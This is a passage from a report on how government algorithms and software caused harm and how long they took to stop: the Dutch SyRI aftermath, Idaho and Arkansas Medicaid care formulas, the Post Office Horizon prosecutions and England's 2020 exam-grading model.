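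In 2022 reporters used documents from the city of Utrecht to show that officials were still profiling dozens of low-income neighbourhoods after the SyRI judgment. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* describes the method as a slightly adapted SyRI, and members of the original coalition agree. The data included water and electricity use, relationships, bank accounts and debts, and one risk indicator was being a single mother who had had a baby while on welfare. Some projects also drew on the risk model from the childcare scandal. The social affairs minister, Carola Schouten, ordered an external review, and the government later announced that it would halt all neighbourhood projects against benefit fraud. Lighthouse Reports gives the month of the announcement as November but not the year, so it came in November 2022 at the earliest, 33 months after the judgment. If these projects count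 as a continuation of SyRI, the lag is nearly eight years instead of five.

The court had left the government room for this by striking down the provisions on SyRI and keeping the section on data exchange. It had ruled against SyRI for lack of safeguards, so the government could also add some and try again with a new law. On 24 April 2020, the day after Van Ark's letter, the cabinet sent parliament a bill on data processing by partnerships, known as the WGS. The coalition protested in its *Brief aan kabinet inzake WGS* (SyRI-coalitie, 2020) that the government had only just accepted the ruling. It nicknamed the bill "Super SyRI" because public bodies and companies would have to pool their data, according to Privacy First's *Civil rights coalition*. SyRI-coalitie (2024) warned that the pooled data could include suspicions and entire blacklists.

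The nickname exaggerates the similarity in one respect. The act covers four existing partnerships, and Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) gives their main targets as organised crime, money laundering and criminal assets, not benefit claimants. The government also added independent privacy audits, committees to advise on lawfulness and extra safeguards for automated analysis. Computable reports that the data protection authority opposed several drafts. In an opinion reproduced by Officiële bekendmakingen, however, the Council of State's advisers thought the amended bill largely met the requirements, although it allowed potentially far-reaching data processing and much would depend on the skill of the staff.

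The WGS took effect on 1 March 2025, and there is no sign so far of a court ruling on it. Campaigners still use the SyRI judgment. In July 2026 Privacy First cited it in court as authority for reviewing a statute and its regulations in full against Article 8 (Privacy First, 2026).

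## Home care cut by formula in Idaho and Arkansas

Medicaid is the US public health programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. The states run it, partly with federal money, and it can pay for carers so that disabled people can live at home instead of in an institution. Idaho and Arkansas both used a formula to decide how much of this help each person got. Unlike most people whose files SyRI searched, disabled people whose care was cut knew it at once, but they had difficulty finding out why.

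### From judgment to formula

Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare sets a yearly budget for each of about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities, who must plan their services within it. U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains the calculation. An assessor visited the person and a relative or guardian and ticked boxes on a six-page form. For using the toilet, for instance, the choices were independent, supervision, assistance or total support. The assessor copied the answers into a computer, and software called the budget tool converted them into dollars. It started from a fixed sum, the "constant", and made an adjustment for each answer:

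budget = constant + sum of the adjustments

For one plaintiff, K.C., the software started with a constant of US$24,476.75 for 2011–12. It subtracted US$3,190.68 because of her age and added US$8,881.87 for her living situation, giving US$30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments.

The assessor described the person's needs but had no say in how much money the tool allotted for them. At one time the department also offered reconsiderations, in which staff reviewed the tool's figure, and 62 per cent of the budgets they reviewed went up. The department then abolished the reconsiderations. The tool's overall error rate was probably lower than 62 per cent, since people with inadequate budgets had the most reason to want a review.

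In July 2011 the department changed the tool's constant, its variables and their weights, according to Midpage (2015), a case-summary site. Courthouse News reports that the benchmark budget fell from US$54,965 to US$24,476. Individual budgets did not all fall by that proportion, because the adjustments changed too, but a person could give the same answers as the year before and get less money. Many people's budgets fell, and their notices stated the new amount without explaining the decrease.

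In Arkansas, nurses used their own judgment to set hours of care until January 2016. The state then merged two home care programmes into one, ARChoices, and began to use a formula called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorts people into groups based on a standard assessment. A person's group largely determines their hours. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the state had used the assessment since 2013, but only to decide who was eligible. The Associated Press (2018) reported that about 8,000 people came under the formula.

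Ethel Jacobs, aged 90, had advanced dementia, could not leave her bed and used a feeding tube. Aides washed, dressed and fed her while her son was at work. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) reports that the new system cut her care from 46 hours a week to 35, and that 47 per cent of the people in the programme lost hours.

### Early orders for a few people

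An American court can issue an injunction before deciding a case if the claimants will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. Cuts to home care fit this test well because a state can refund a false debt years later but cannot make up for meals that someone missed for lack of help. The injunction may protect only the people who sued, unless the judge extends it to a class.

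The Idaho plaintiffs sued on 18 January 2012, about six months after the first notices, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents them. Judge B. Lynn Winmill blocked the cuts and restored the earlier budgets, at first only for the named plaintiffs, as Midpage's *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2014) records. There were only 16 of them, even after a second, nearly identical lawsuit joined the first. In 2014 Winmill extended the injunction to everyone in the programme, which the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* presents as a statewide restoration of care. This extension counts as the stop, nearly three years after the first harm, although the tool kept running.

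In Arkansas, Jacobs won in federal court by November 2016. After a three-day trial, the judge ordered the state to restore her hours until it explained in writing the specific reasons for changing them. The ruling covered only her, so the state had to restore just 11 hours of care a week. The agency could lose the case and keep its formula, much as Australia's Human Services kept its method when it gave up individual robodebts.

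Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, had also challenged his cut in federal court. In January 2017 he and six other people sued in state court, alleging that the formula had reduced their hours by an average of 43 per cent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The judge granted a temporary restraining order (a short-term injunction), which the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that November. The wider ban came in May 2018, 28 months after the formula took effect.

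### How Idaho built its tool

The ACLU says that Idaho at first called the reasons for its cuts "trade secrets". The injunction required the department to let the plaintiffs copy specified documents behind their budgets. In a later partial settlement, the department agreed that participants and the public could inspect and copy its formulas and data.

The department had built the tool from 2009 and 2010 records. Most of them turned out to be useless.

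| Stage | Records | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 3,512 | 100% |
| Left after discarding plainly wrong records | About 2,200 | 63% |
| Loaded into the statistical software | 998 | 28% |
| Usable by the software | 733 | 21% |

Hundreds of records had identity numbers that matched nobody in the department's systems. Others had incomplete totals for past care, and one gave a participant a budget of US$24 million. The software could not use the last 265 records, and the department did not find out why. A later analysis showed that they lacked crucial assessment data. According to the ruling, 66 per cent of the records were discarded, but that figure seems to leave out the first batch. Of all 3,512 records, 79 per cent were discarded.

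The department argued that the final sample was still statistically large enough, but a large sample is representative only if the surviving records resemble the missing ones. The department's own analyst, Derrick Snow, found substantially too few records from the region around Caldwell, and thought that a change in record-keeping there had left the data incomplete. Winmill also thought that so many known errors were a sign of others nobody had found.

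Jean Christensen, a programme manager, estimated that about 15 per cent of participants might need a larger budget than the tool set. Snow's estimate was up to 10 per cent. In a programme of 3,600 people, those estimates come to roughly 360 to 540 people. The department replied that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, which can be true even if hundreds of participants have too little. It had never counted how many budgets were insufficient.

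The department also knew that it should recalculate the tool every year and had not done so. The plaintiffs needed the lawsuit to expose the tool's faults, and the department stopped testing for them once it was sued. Christensen testified that the department had always meant to test the tool regularly, but had received legal advice to halt testing and improvements during the lawsuit.

### The right to an explanation

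The US Constitution, like Michigan's, guarantees due process before a state takes property, and the courts treat an existing Medicaid benefit as property. In June 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the Idaho injunction. According to the summary in Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the court said a notice must give the reasons for an agency's intended action. Without them, a person whose budget fell cannot show that the reason is wrong.

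Judges decide how much process the state owes a person by weighing how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how far another safeguard would prevent it, and what that safeguard would cost the government. Winmill applied this test on 28 March 2016. He had already found the tool unreliable, so it mattered a great deal whether people could appeal against its errors.

A person who wanted a bigger budget had to show a need related to "health and safety", a phrase that neither the legislature nor the department had defined. If a manager refused the request, the department did not say why. Almost 39 per cent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and nobody was paid specifically to help with appeals. When a lawyer asked Christensen how the department made sure that people without help could still appeal, she answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

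The department also barred participants from using their assessment booklets at hearings, because the publisher objected to copying. Participants could only look at particular questions and answers. Assessors scored each person's abilities in the booklet, which was about 20 pages long, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Winmill pointed out that nobody could prove an error in the booklet without it. He thought a confidentiality order, limited to the relevant pages, would protect most of the publisher's interests.

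Winmill ruled that the tool's unreliability arbitrarily deprived people of their property, but he did not order the department to stop using it. The experts disagreed about how to repair it, and he thought an agreed solution would be better than one he imposed. He gave the department 90 days to submit plans for improving and testing the tool, defining "health and safety", finding each person a suitable representative and making the booklet available in appeals. He rejected the plaintiffs' claim that budget limits in themselves discriminated against people with developmental disabilities.

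The two sides then settled, and Winmill approved the terms in January 2017. The department promised a new tool. Until it was ready, each person could keep the highest budget they had received since 1 July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. This protected people who had an adequate budget before the change. It probably did less for anyone who joined later, because even their highest budget may have come from the faulty tool.

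### The duty to consult

The lawyers in the Arkansas state case relied instead on the agency's duty to consult the public. Before an agency adopts a binding rule, it ordinarily has to announce the proposal and let the public comment. Claimants need to show only that the agency did not do this properly, so they do not have to understand the formula or prove that it is inaccurate.

On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the Arkansas department had not given adequate public notice. He barred it from using the formula until it adopted the rules properly, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

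An agency can cure this kind of defect by repeating the procedure, but Arkansas tried a quicker route. That same week, a legislative committee approved an emergency rule with the same formula. The rule took effect that Friday, and Griffen suspended it the following Monday, reasoning that recipients would otherwise probably lose hours before they could comment (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018)). He also held the department in contempt of court. By then the department was preparing a permanent rule for September (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* (2018)).

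Griffen's ban on the formula left Arkansas without an approved fallback process. The state could not simply return to relying on nurses' judgment, because the federal Medicaid agency had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that a federal official wrote, in an email filed in court, that the agency had approved no alternative and would not accept "professional discretion".

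In April 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding and held that the emergency rule had been valid, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). Two justices dissented, including Chief Justice Dan Kemp, who wrote that the department appeared to have got round Griffen's order by "running to the legislature". He added that the department had not shown that it asked the federal agency about other methods.

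By the time of that ruling, the department had adopted a new rule and the lower court had dissolved its injunction, as the Supreme Court of Arkansas notes in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). Johnson and colleagues count the formula as abandoned three years after it began, but Griffen's order banned it only until the state followed the proper procedure. The state could have brought it back if it had been willing to wait and consult.

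### The price of the Idaho case

In 2016 Winmill awarded the Idaho plaintiffs US$400,234.26 in lawyers' fees for the first four years. The department did not dispute the hours or the hourly rates, but it wanted to postpone a decision on US$173,547.50, including fees for investigating the budget tool. Winmill refused, because the plaintiffs could not have made their successful arguments without understanding the tool. He later awarded another US$115,380 for the work of getting a deadline for the tool's replacement, bringing the total to about US$516,000.

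The state has to pay because federal civil rights law lets winning plaintiffs recover their legal fees. The sum is about 3 per cent of the US$16 million in care that the ACLU said the 2014 injunction would restore. But a disabled person who had lost a few thousand dollars of care could hardly have paid for the case, and the lawyers worked for four years before this award.

### Still waiting for a new tool

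The settlement aimed to have the new tool ready by 2019. When the department missed that goal, Winmill ordered it to finish by June 2022, and it missed that date too. His second *Memorandum Decision and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2025) explains how the project failed.

The department had chosen a new assessment, the Supports Intensity Scale. In 2021 Idaho accepted extra federal money for home care during the pandemic. The department says the federal agency then told it to run the old and new assessments side by side while the conditions on that money applied. The department decided to delay the new assessment until those conditions expired in March 2024. It didn't look for money to run both or ask the court for more time.

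Meanwhile the plaintiffs' lawyers asked to see the new assessment's manual, but its publisher refused. In 2023 another federal judge, Dale, ruled that people appealing against a budget cut must be able to get the relevant information when they questioned how an assessor had used the scale (Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023)). After the ruling, the publisher stopped working with Idaho, so the department had to start again and the plaintiffs stayed on the old tool.

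Winmill accepted that nobody had foreseen the problem. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had compared three assessments before the department chose this one. But his 2016 ruling had dealt with almost the same dispute over the old assessment's booklet, so both sides had good reason to ask about the manual at the start.

On 31 March 2025 the judge held the department in contempt for delaying the new tool on its own authority, though he called the question close and said the department had made serious efforts. He ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for one more year of monitoring. After more than 13 years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise settlements meant to reform whole state departments.

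Idaho's account to its legislators puts more of the blame on the lawsuit. Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) says that the plaintiffs' lawyers raised new concerns shortly before the 2022 launch, and that the court ordered the state to find a different model. It does not mention the department's own decision to wait. In January 2026, nine years after the settlement, the department said it was back at "square one".

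The missing tool then became an argument for cutting funding for the care. Legislators had raised pay rates in 2022 for companies that help disabled people live at home, and some said they had meant part of the increase to support the new tool. In 2026 they voted to take back US$21.8 million for the year starting on 1 July, according to Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026). Together with an earlier cut, this lowered the companies' rates for the care by 10 per cent.

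## The Post Office Horizon prosecutions

The Post Office, a company owned by the British state, has used the Horizon accounting system in its branches since 1999. The technology firm Fujitsu supplied and ran the system. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing, and in England and Wales the Post Office itself prosecuted the people who ran the branches. According to *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025), about 1,000 people across the United Kingdom were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015.

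Michigan's MiDAS could issue a fraud finding overnight by itself, but with Horizon, investigators and lawyers chose whom to prosecute, and courts convicted them. These prosecutions belong in this report because Horizon's figures largely settled the outcome. If Horizon showed £20,000 missing and the operator could not explain the shortfall, little remained in dispute.

The Post Office stopped using Horizon's figures as proof of a crime but, as in Michigan, the software stayed in use. Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* reports that in May 2026 the Post Office awarded the consultancy Accenture £322.8 million to run Horizon, and chose another firm to supply new till software.

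### From keystroke to shortfall

Most branches belong to sub-postmasters, self-employed people who run a post office, often inside their own shop. At the end of each accounting period they count the cash and compare it with Horizon's total:

shortfall = cash Horizon expects − cash in the branch

A shortfall can mean that somebody stole or miscounted money, or that the expected figure is wrong. The Post Office treated the last explanation as practically impossible.

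One bug the High Court examined in 2019 is named after Dalmellington, a Scottish village. It affected outreach branches, small part-time services that get their cash from a main branch. In October 2015 a sub-postmistress moved £8,000 to her outreach branch in a sealed pouch with a barcode. She scanned the barcode on arrival and pressed Enter to accept the delivery. Horizon recorded the £8,000 but failed to close the screen, so she pressed Enter again, and each press recorded the same pouch as a new delivery.

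| Presses of Enter | Cash recorded as delivered | Cash actually delivered | False shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £8,000 | £8,000 | £0 |
| 2 | £16,000 | £8,000 | £8,000 |
| 3 | £24,000 | £8,000 | £16,000 |
| 4 | £32,000 | £8,000 | £24,000 |

Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 duplicate deliveries at 88 branches, going back to 2010. This bug was one of the easier ones to catch because the main branch's books showed a single pouch leaving, so anyone who compared the two sets of books could see that three of the deliveries had never happened. The Post Office had corrected most of the duplicates. Other bugs left no second record to compare, so an operator who could see only her own branch's transactions had little chance of tracing them.

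When money was missing from a branch, the Post Office usually argued that the operator or her staff must have taken or lost it, because only they could change the branch's accounts. But Fujitsu's engineers could insert transactions into those accounts from their offices. In the version of Horizon used until 2010, such an entry could appear under the operator's user name. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, described this remote access on BBC television in August 2015, while the Post Office was still denying it. The Post Office conceded the full extent of the access only during the High Court case.

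Remote access meant that prosecutors could no longer rule out everyone but the operator as the cause of a shortfall, and that a log with her name on it was no longer good evidence of what she had done. It did not prove that an engineer had caused any particular shortfall.

### The presumption and the contract

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (UK government, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, explains that courts therefore accepted a shortfall in Horizon as real unless the sub-postmaster on trial could show that the computer was at fault.

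Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 previously required anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997 without proposing a replacement. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, the year Horizon began to reach the branches.

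Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* describes a low threshold for rebutting the presumption, after which the prosecution must prove the record reliable to the criminal standard. Shopkeepers on trial had difficulty reaching even that threshold, because Fujitsu kept the log of known errors and they did not know it existed.

Section 69 might not have prevented many of the convictions. Fujitsu employees signed statements for the Post Office's prosecutions that the computer had been operating properly, and prosecutors could have used the same statements to satisfy the old law. But the law would at least have made Horizon's reliability a routine question at trial, for the prosecution to answer.

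Outside the criminal courts, the Post Office also treated operators as responsible for every loss, although their contract made them responsible only for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error. From 2005 an operator with a shortfall could not open the next accounting period without paying the money or accepting it as a debt. Some signed off accounts they knew did not balance, hoping that the error would correct itself, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. The Post Office sometimes offered to drop a theft charge if the operator admitted false accounting, and in some cases it also required the operator not to blame Horizon.

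Together, the presumption and the contract meant that the Post Office never had to find out where the money had gone. They also isolated the victims. Each shortfall looked like one person's failure, and helpline staff told callers that nobody else was having trouble. Every guilty plea then added to the company's evidence that Horizon worked. According to the figures in City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, all but 50 to 60 of the accused were convicted, a rate of about 95 per cent.

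### Sixteen years of prosecutions

| Date | Event | Years since 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Post Office settles the Cleveleys case | 5 |
| May 2009 | *Computer Weekly* reports on seven operators | 10 |
| July 2013 | Second Sight's interim report | 14 |
| 2015 | Last wrongful convictions | 16 |
| December 2019 | High Court finds Horizon unreliable | 20 |
| April 2021 | Court of Appeal quashes 39 convictions | 22 |
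| January 2024 | Television drama | 25 |
| May 2024 | Act quashes most of the rest | 25 |

Operators complained about unexplained shortfalls from the start of the roll-out. One of them, Alan Bates, ran a branch in north Wales and began campaigning after he lost it in 2003. Most of the early complaints were each about a single branch's accounts, so they do not count as warnings about the method under the definition used for the other cases.

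The Post Office received a clearer warning in the Cleveleys case, a dispute with a sub-postmistress in Lancashire. An expert instructed by both sides concluded that the technology in her branch was clearly defective. The Post Office paid to settle the case in 2004 and continued to prosecute other people.

*Computer Weekly*, a trade magazine, published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in May 2009. The article did more to connect isolated sub-postmasters than to put pressure on the Post Office. They formed an action group within months, but the prosecutions continued. In November 2010 a court jailed Seema Misra, who was pregnant, after a trial in which her defence had challenged Horizon directly. A Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the verdict would deter other defendants from blaming the system.

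Under pressure from a group of MPs, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight in 2012. In its interim report of July 2013, the firm said it had so far found no system-wide fault in the software, but it disclosed two bugs that had affected 76 branches. Within days Simon Clarke, a barrister at the law firm that handled Post Office prosecutions, advised that a Fujitsu engineer who had vouched for Horizon in court had known of bugs and failed to disclose them. Clarke thought the Post Office should not use him as a witness again.

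The Post Office brought few cases after that, and the last wrongful conviction counted by the inquiry was in 2015. The Post Office publicly admitted nothing about the evidence behind the earlier cases. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that in 2015 the company dismissed Second Sight, closed the mediation scheme it had set up for operators, and sent the magazine a threatening letter.

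Lawyers working for the Post Office therefore did more than any court to end the prosecutions. It is hard to call that an internal stop, since Clarke was responding to a report that existed only because reporters and MPs had pressed for one. The prosecutions stopped about 16 years after the first harm, a lag more than three times as long as Robodebt lasted. The lag is about 20 years if the harmful use includes the Post Office's insistence, in disputes over money, that Horizon was right.

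### Bates v Post Office

A civil case ended that insistence. Bates and 554 other operators sued together, and the High Court accepted their claims as group litigation in 2017. With money from a litigation funder, the group could pay for a software expert and months of argument, which would have made no financial sense for a single operator with a £25,000 shortfall. The court also ordered the disclosure of documents that no lone defendant had obtained, including Fujitsu's log of known errors.

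The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money fighting the case, according to Computer Weekly. In March 2019 the judge, Mr Justice Fraser, rejected the Post Office's reading of the operators' contract. The company responded by asking him to step down, alleging bias, but the request failed. On 11 December that year it agreed to pay the claimants £58 million.

The Post Office settled only after Fraser had heard the evidence about the software, which was too late to avoid a ruling. His judgment, published on 16 December, found that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs in both versions could cause false shortfalls. Robodebt's defenders had avoided a ruling for years by settling early.

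The claimants kept little of the settlement, which averaged about £104,000 each, because most of it went on legal costs. The judgment mattered far more because it gave everybody else official findings to rely on. Fraser could not quash convictions, which required a criminal appeal for each person. A Crown Court overturned the first six convictions in December 2020. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 of the 42 people who had appealed, calling the prosecutions an affront to the public conscience. It dismissed the other three appeals because Horizon's figures had not been essential to those prosecutions.

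### The drama and the Act

ITV broadcast *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* in the first week of January 2024, and more than 10 million people watched it. Within days the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised a law to clear the victims. Lloyd writes in *Post Office scandal* that the fight for justice accelerated dramatically after the broadcast.

Almost everything in the drama had been available in Fraser's judgment for four years. The drama mattered because redress was so slow. Fewer than 100 people had cleared their names in the three years since the first successful appeals. At about 30 a year, clearing the remaining 900 or so would have taken three decades, and many of the victims were already old. Some had never appealed because they wanted nothing more to do with courts.

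The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act became law on 24 May 2024. It automatically quashed convictions that met its conditions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The conviction had to be for theft, fraud, false accounting or a similar offence, allegedly committed between September 1996 and the end of 2018 by someone working in a branch that used Horizon. Scotland passed its own Act a few weeks later.

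Parliament had never overturned convictions on this scale, and critics objected that courts should decide guilt. The Act almost certainly cleared some people who had stolen. The government accepted this in order to act quickly, and required anyone claiming compensation to sign a statement of innocence. The Act also excluded cases that the Court of Appeal had already considered, which was unfair to people who had appealed early and lost. They kept their convictions, while people with equally weak cases who had never appealed were cleared.

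Prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions fell outside it as well. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the department brought about 100 of them for alleged benefit fraud, with the Post Office's help. The department had still not finished reviewing them in July 2026.

Of the three outside forces, the litigants probably made the largest difference. The reporters brought the victims together and helped start the events that ended the prosecutions, but for ten years the Post Office could dismiss their reports as allegations. The court's findings in the lawsuit then confirmed what they had reported. Without those findings, ministers could hardly have asked Parliament to annul hundreds of convictions on the basis of a television drama alone. The drama sped up the annulment, but it aired nearly a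 decade after the last conviction.

### What the inquiry has published

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, began in 2020 and gained the power to compel witnesses in 2021. It heard 298 witnesses, according to its *Summary of the Inquiry*. The first volume of its report, on the human impact and redress, appeared on 8 July 2025.

Williams found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide, 10 of whom had attempted it. He saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them, though some news reports left out that qualification. About 10,000 people were eligible for redress at the time. Most had never been charged with a crime but had lost money, a business or both. He also concluded that senior and junior Post Office staff knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could make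 errors.

The remaining five volumes cover who knew what, and when. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026), dated 8 July, Williams wrote that he was still some months from finishing and would publish all five together. He must first let everyone he criticises respond. In mid-November 2026 the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry still had only the first volume on its website. The remaining volumes may therefore reveal a warning earlier than the first one now known.

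The delay also holds up the criminal investigation. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026), by the journalist Nick Wallis, reports that the police will not recommend charges before they have seen the inquiry's full report. They had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest by spring 2026 and hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that the police need almost twice as many investigators to meet that date.

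Compensation has moved faster since the drama. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* gives a total of about £1,731 million paid to more than 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026, an average of just under £124,000 each. The scheme for people with convictions stays open until 31 July 2027, more than 27 years after the first prosecutions. Taxpayers have paid the cost so far. In June 2026 a committee of MPs complained that Fujitsu had named neither an amount nor a date for its contribution, according to LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

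Williams made 19 recommendations. The one most relevant to other failed systems was to create a permanent public body to run redress schemes for people wronged by any public authority, so that the government need not set up a new one after each scandal. The Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) only "acknowledged" that proposal and promised a fuller answer by summer 2026.

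### The presumption in 2026

The rule that helped to convict the operators was still in force after their convictions were overturned. The government asked for evidence on it in January 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill to bring back section 69, but withdrew it after the debate, hoping the government would offer an alternative (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

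Ministers of both main parties have defended the presumption on practical grounds. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* quotes two of them arguing that almost every criminal case now includes computer evidence and that a change would delay the courts. This is a fair objection to demanding proof for every text message and till receipt, but it is much weaker where a computer's figure is the main evidence that a crime took place, as it was for many sub-postmasters. A narrower rule could require the prosecution to disclose known faults only in those cases.

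By March the government planned to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle cases. Peers who had discussed the plan with the minister welcomed it but complained that it would leave the presumption in place, according to Parallel Parliament. Baroness Kidron called the plan a "quick fix" and asked how defendants would challenge a system they could not inspect. The bill became law on 8 May, and it is unclear whether the promised rules have followed.

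Between 1992 and 2000, some branches used an older program called Capture, which ran on floppy disks. A 2024 report by the advisory firm Kroll found that it too was likely to be faulty. The first Capture conviction had reached the Court of Appeal by March 2026, and the Post Office opposed the appeal. The convicted woman had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

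## England's 2020 exam grades, withdrawn in four days

Most university applicants in England take A levels, exams taken at 18. In 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, there were no exams, and a statistical model decided most of the grades. Students received them on 13 August, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, abandoned them four days later, on 17 August, whereas the Horizon prosecutions had lasted about 16 years.

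### A year without exams

The government cancelled the summer exams on 18 March. On 31 March the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to that of earlier years. As its *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out, Ofqual then asked schools for two things in each subject: the grade each pupil would most likely have got in the exam, and a ranking of the pupils from strongest to weakest.

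The teachers' grades were too high to meet Williamson's direction. If Ofqual had awarded them, the share of A-level grades at A or A* (the top grade) would have risen from 25.2 per cent in 2019 to 37.7 per cent. The year before, it had changed by about one point. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how a pupil would do on a good day. If ten pupils are all capable of a B but three will have a bad day, and their teacher can't tell which three, the teacher will reasonably predict ten Bs, and three of the predictions will be too high.

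Ofqual trusted teachers' rankings of their pupils more than the grades they predicted. In earlier research, teachers had predicted the exact grade only about half the time, but they were fairly good at judging which pupils were stronger.

### The formula

For each school and subject, the model first worked out how many of each grade to give. The core of it was

Pₖⱼ = (1 − rⱼ)cₖⱼ + rⱼ(cₖⱼ + qₖⱼ − pₖⱼ)

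which simplifies to

Pₖⱼ = cₖⱼ + rⱼ(qₖⱼ − pₖⱼ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| j, k | The school and the grade |
| Pₖⱼ | Share of this year's pupils at school j to receive grade k or higher |
| cₖⱼ | Share of the school's pupils who got grade k or higher in up to three earlier years |
| qₖⱼ | Share of this year's pupils who would get grade k or higher if they did as well as pupils nationally with similar earlier results |
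| pₖⱼ | The same expected share for the school's past pupils |
| rⱼ | Share of pupils whose earlier results are on record, for past or present pupils, whichever is lower |

The earlier results were from GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16. If the 2020 pupils had done as well in them as past pupils had, the model gave the school the same distribution of grades as before. It then assigned those grades to pupils in the order their teachers had ranked them. Finally, Ofqual adjusted the grade boundaries nationally, which could change the grades of pupils near a boundary. Except in small classes, the model did not use the grades teachers had proposed.

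Suppose 50 pupils have taken a subject at a school in past years, all with middling GCSE results. None got an A*, one got an A, seven got a B and 15 got a C. This year the school has 20 pupils in the subject. Nineteen also have middling GCSE results, but one girl's are in the top tenth nationally, and her teachers expect her to get an A*. In a sample table that Ofqual published, 36.1 per cent of pupils in the top tenth got an A*, compared with 0.2 per cent in the sixth tenth, which is where the other pupils are. Everyone's GCSE results are on record, so r is 1.

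| Grade or higher | c | p | q | P | P × 20 pupils | Whole pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0.4 | 0 |
| A | 2.0% | 3.8% | 7.5% | 5.7% | 1.1 | 1 |
| B | 16.0% | 16.7% | 20.6% | 19.9% | 4.0 | 4 |
| C | 46.0% | 45.8% | 48.5% | 48.7% | 9.7 | 10 |

The formula takes account of the girl's GCSEs, but they give the school only 0.4 of an A*, which rounds to none. She is first in the ranking, so she gets the only A. The pupil ranked second gets a B, however good he is. At another school with the same intake, where 10 per cent of past pupils had got an A*, P would be 11.8 per cent, so the school would have two A*s to give and the girl would get one.

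### The exception for small classes

A school's record says little about a class of three, so Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' grades in small classes. It measured size by the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the total past entry:

H = 1 / (0.5/n₁ + 0.5/n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of pupils this year and n₂ is the total number in the earlier years. Ofqual used the teachers' grades if H was below 5, only the statistical model if H was above 15, and a mix of the two in between. For a class of 8 at a school with 24 past pupils, H is 12, so the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − 12)/10, or 30 per cent.

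Because teachers' grades were generally too high, this exception favoured subjects with few pupils. About 69 per cent of schools entering pupils for music had small groups, compared with 9 per cent for mathematics. The share of A and A* grades rose by 16.5 percentage points in music and by 0.8 in mathematics.

Private schools gained most among the main types of school. Their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, from 43.9 to 48.6 per cent. The share at sixth-form and further education colleges, which often teach large groups, rose by only 0.3 points, to 20.8 per cent. Small classes probably explain much of the difference, although Ofqual did not publish a breakdown that would show whether they do.

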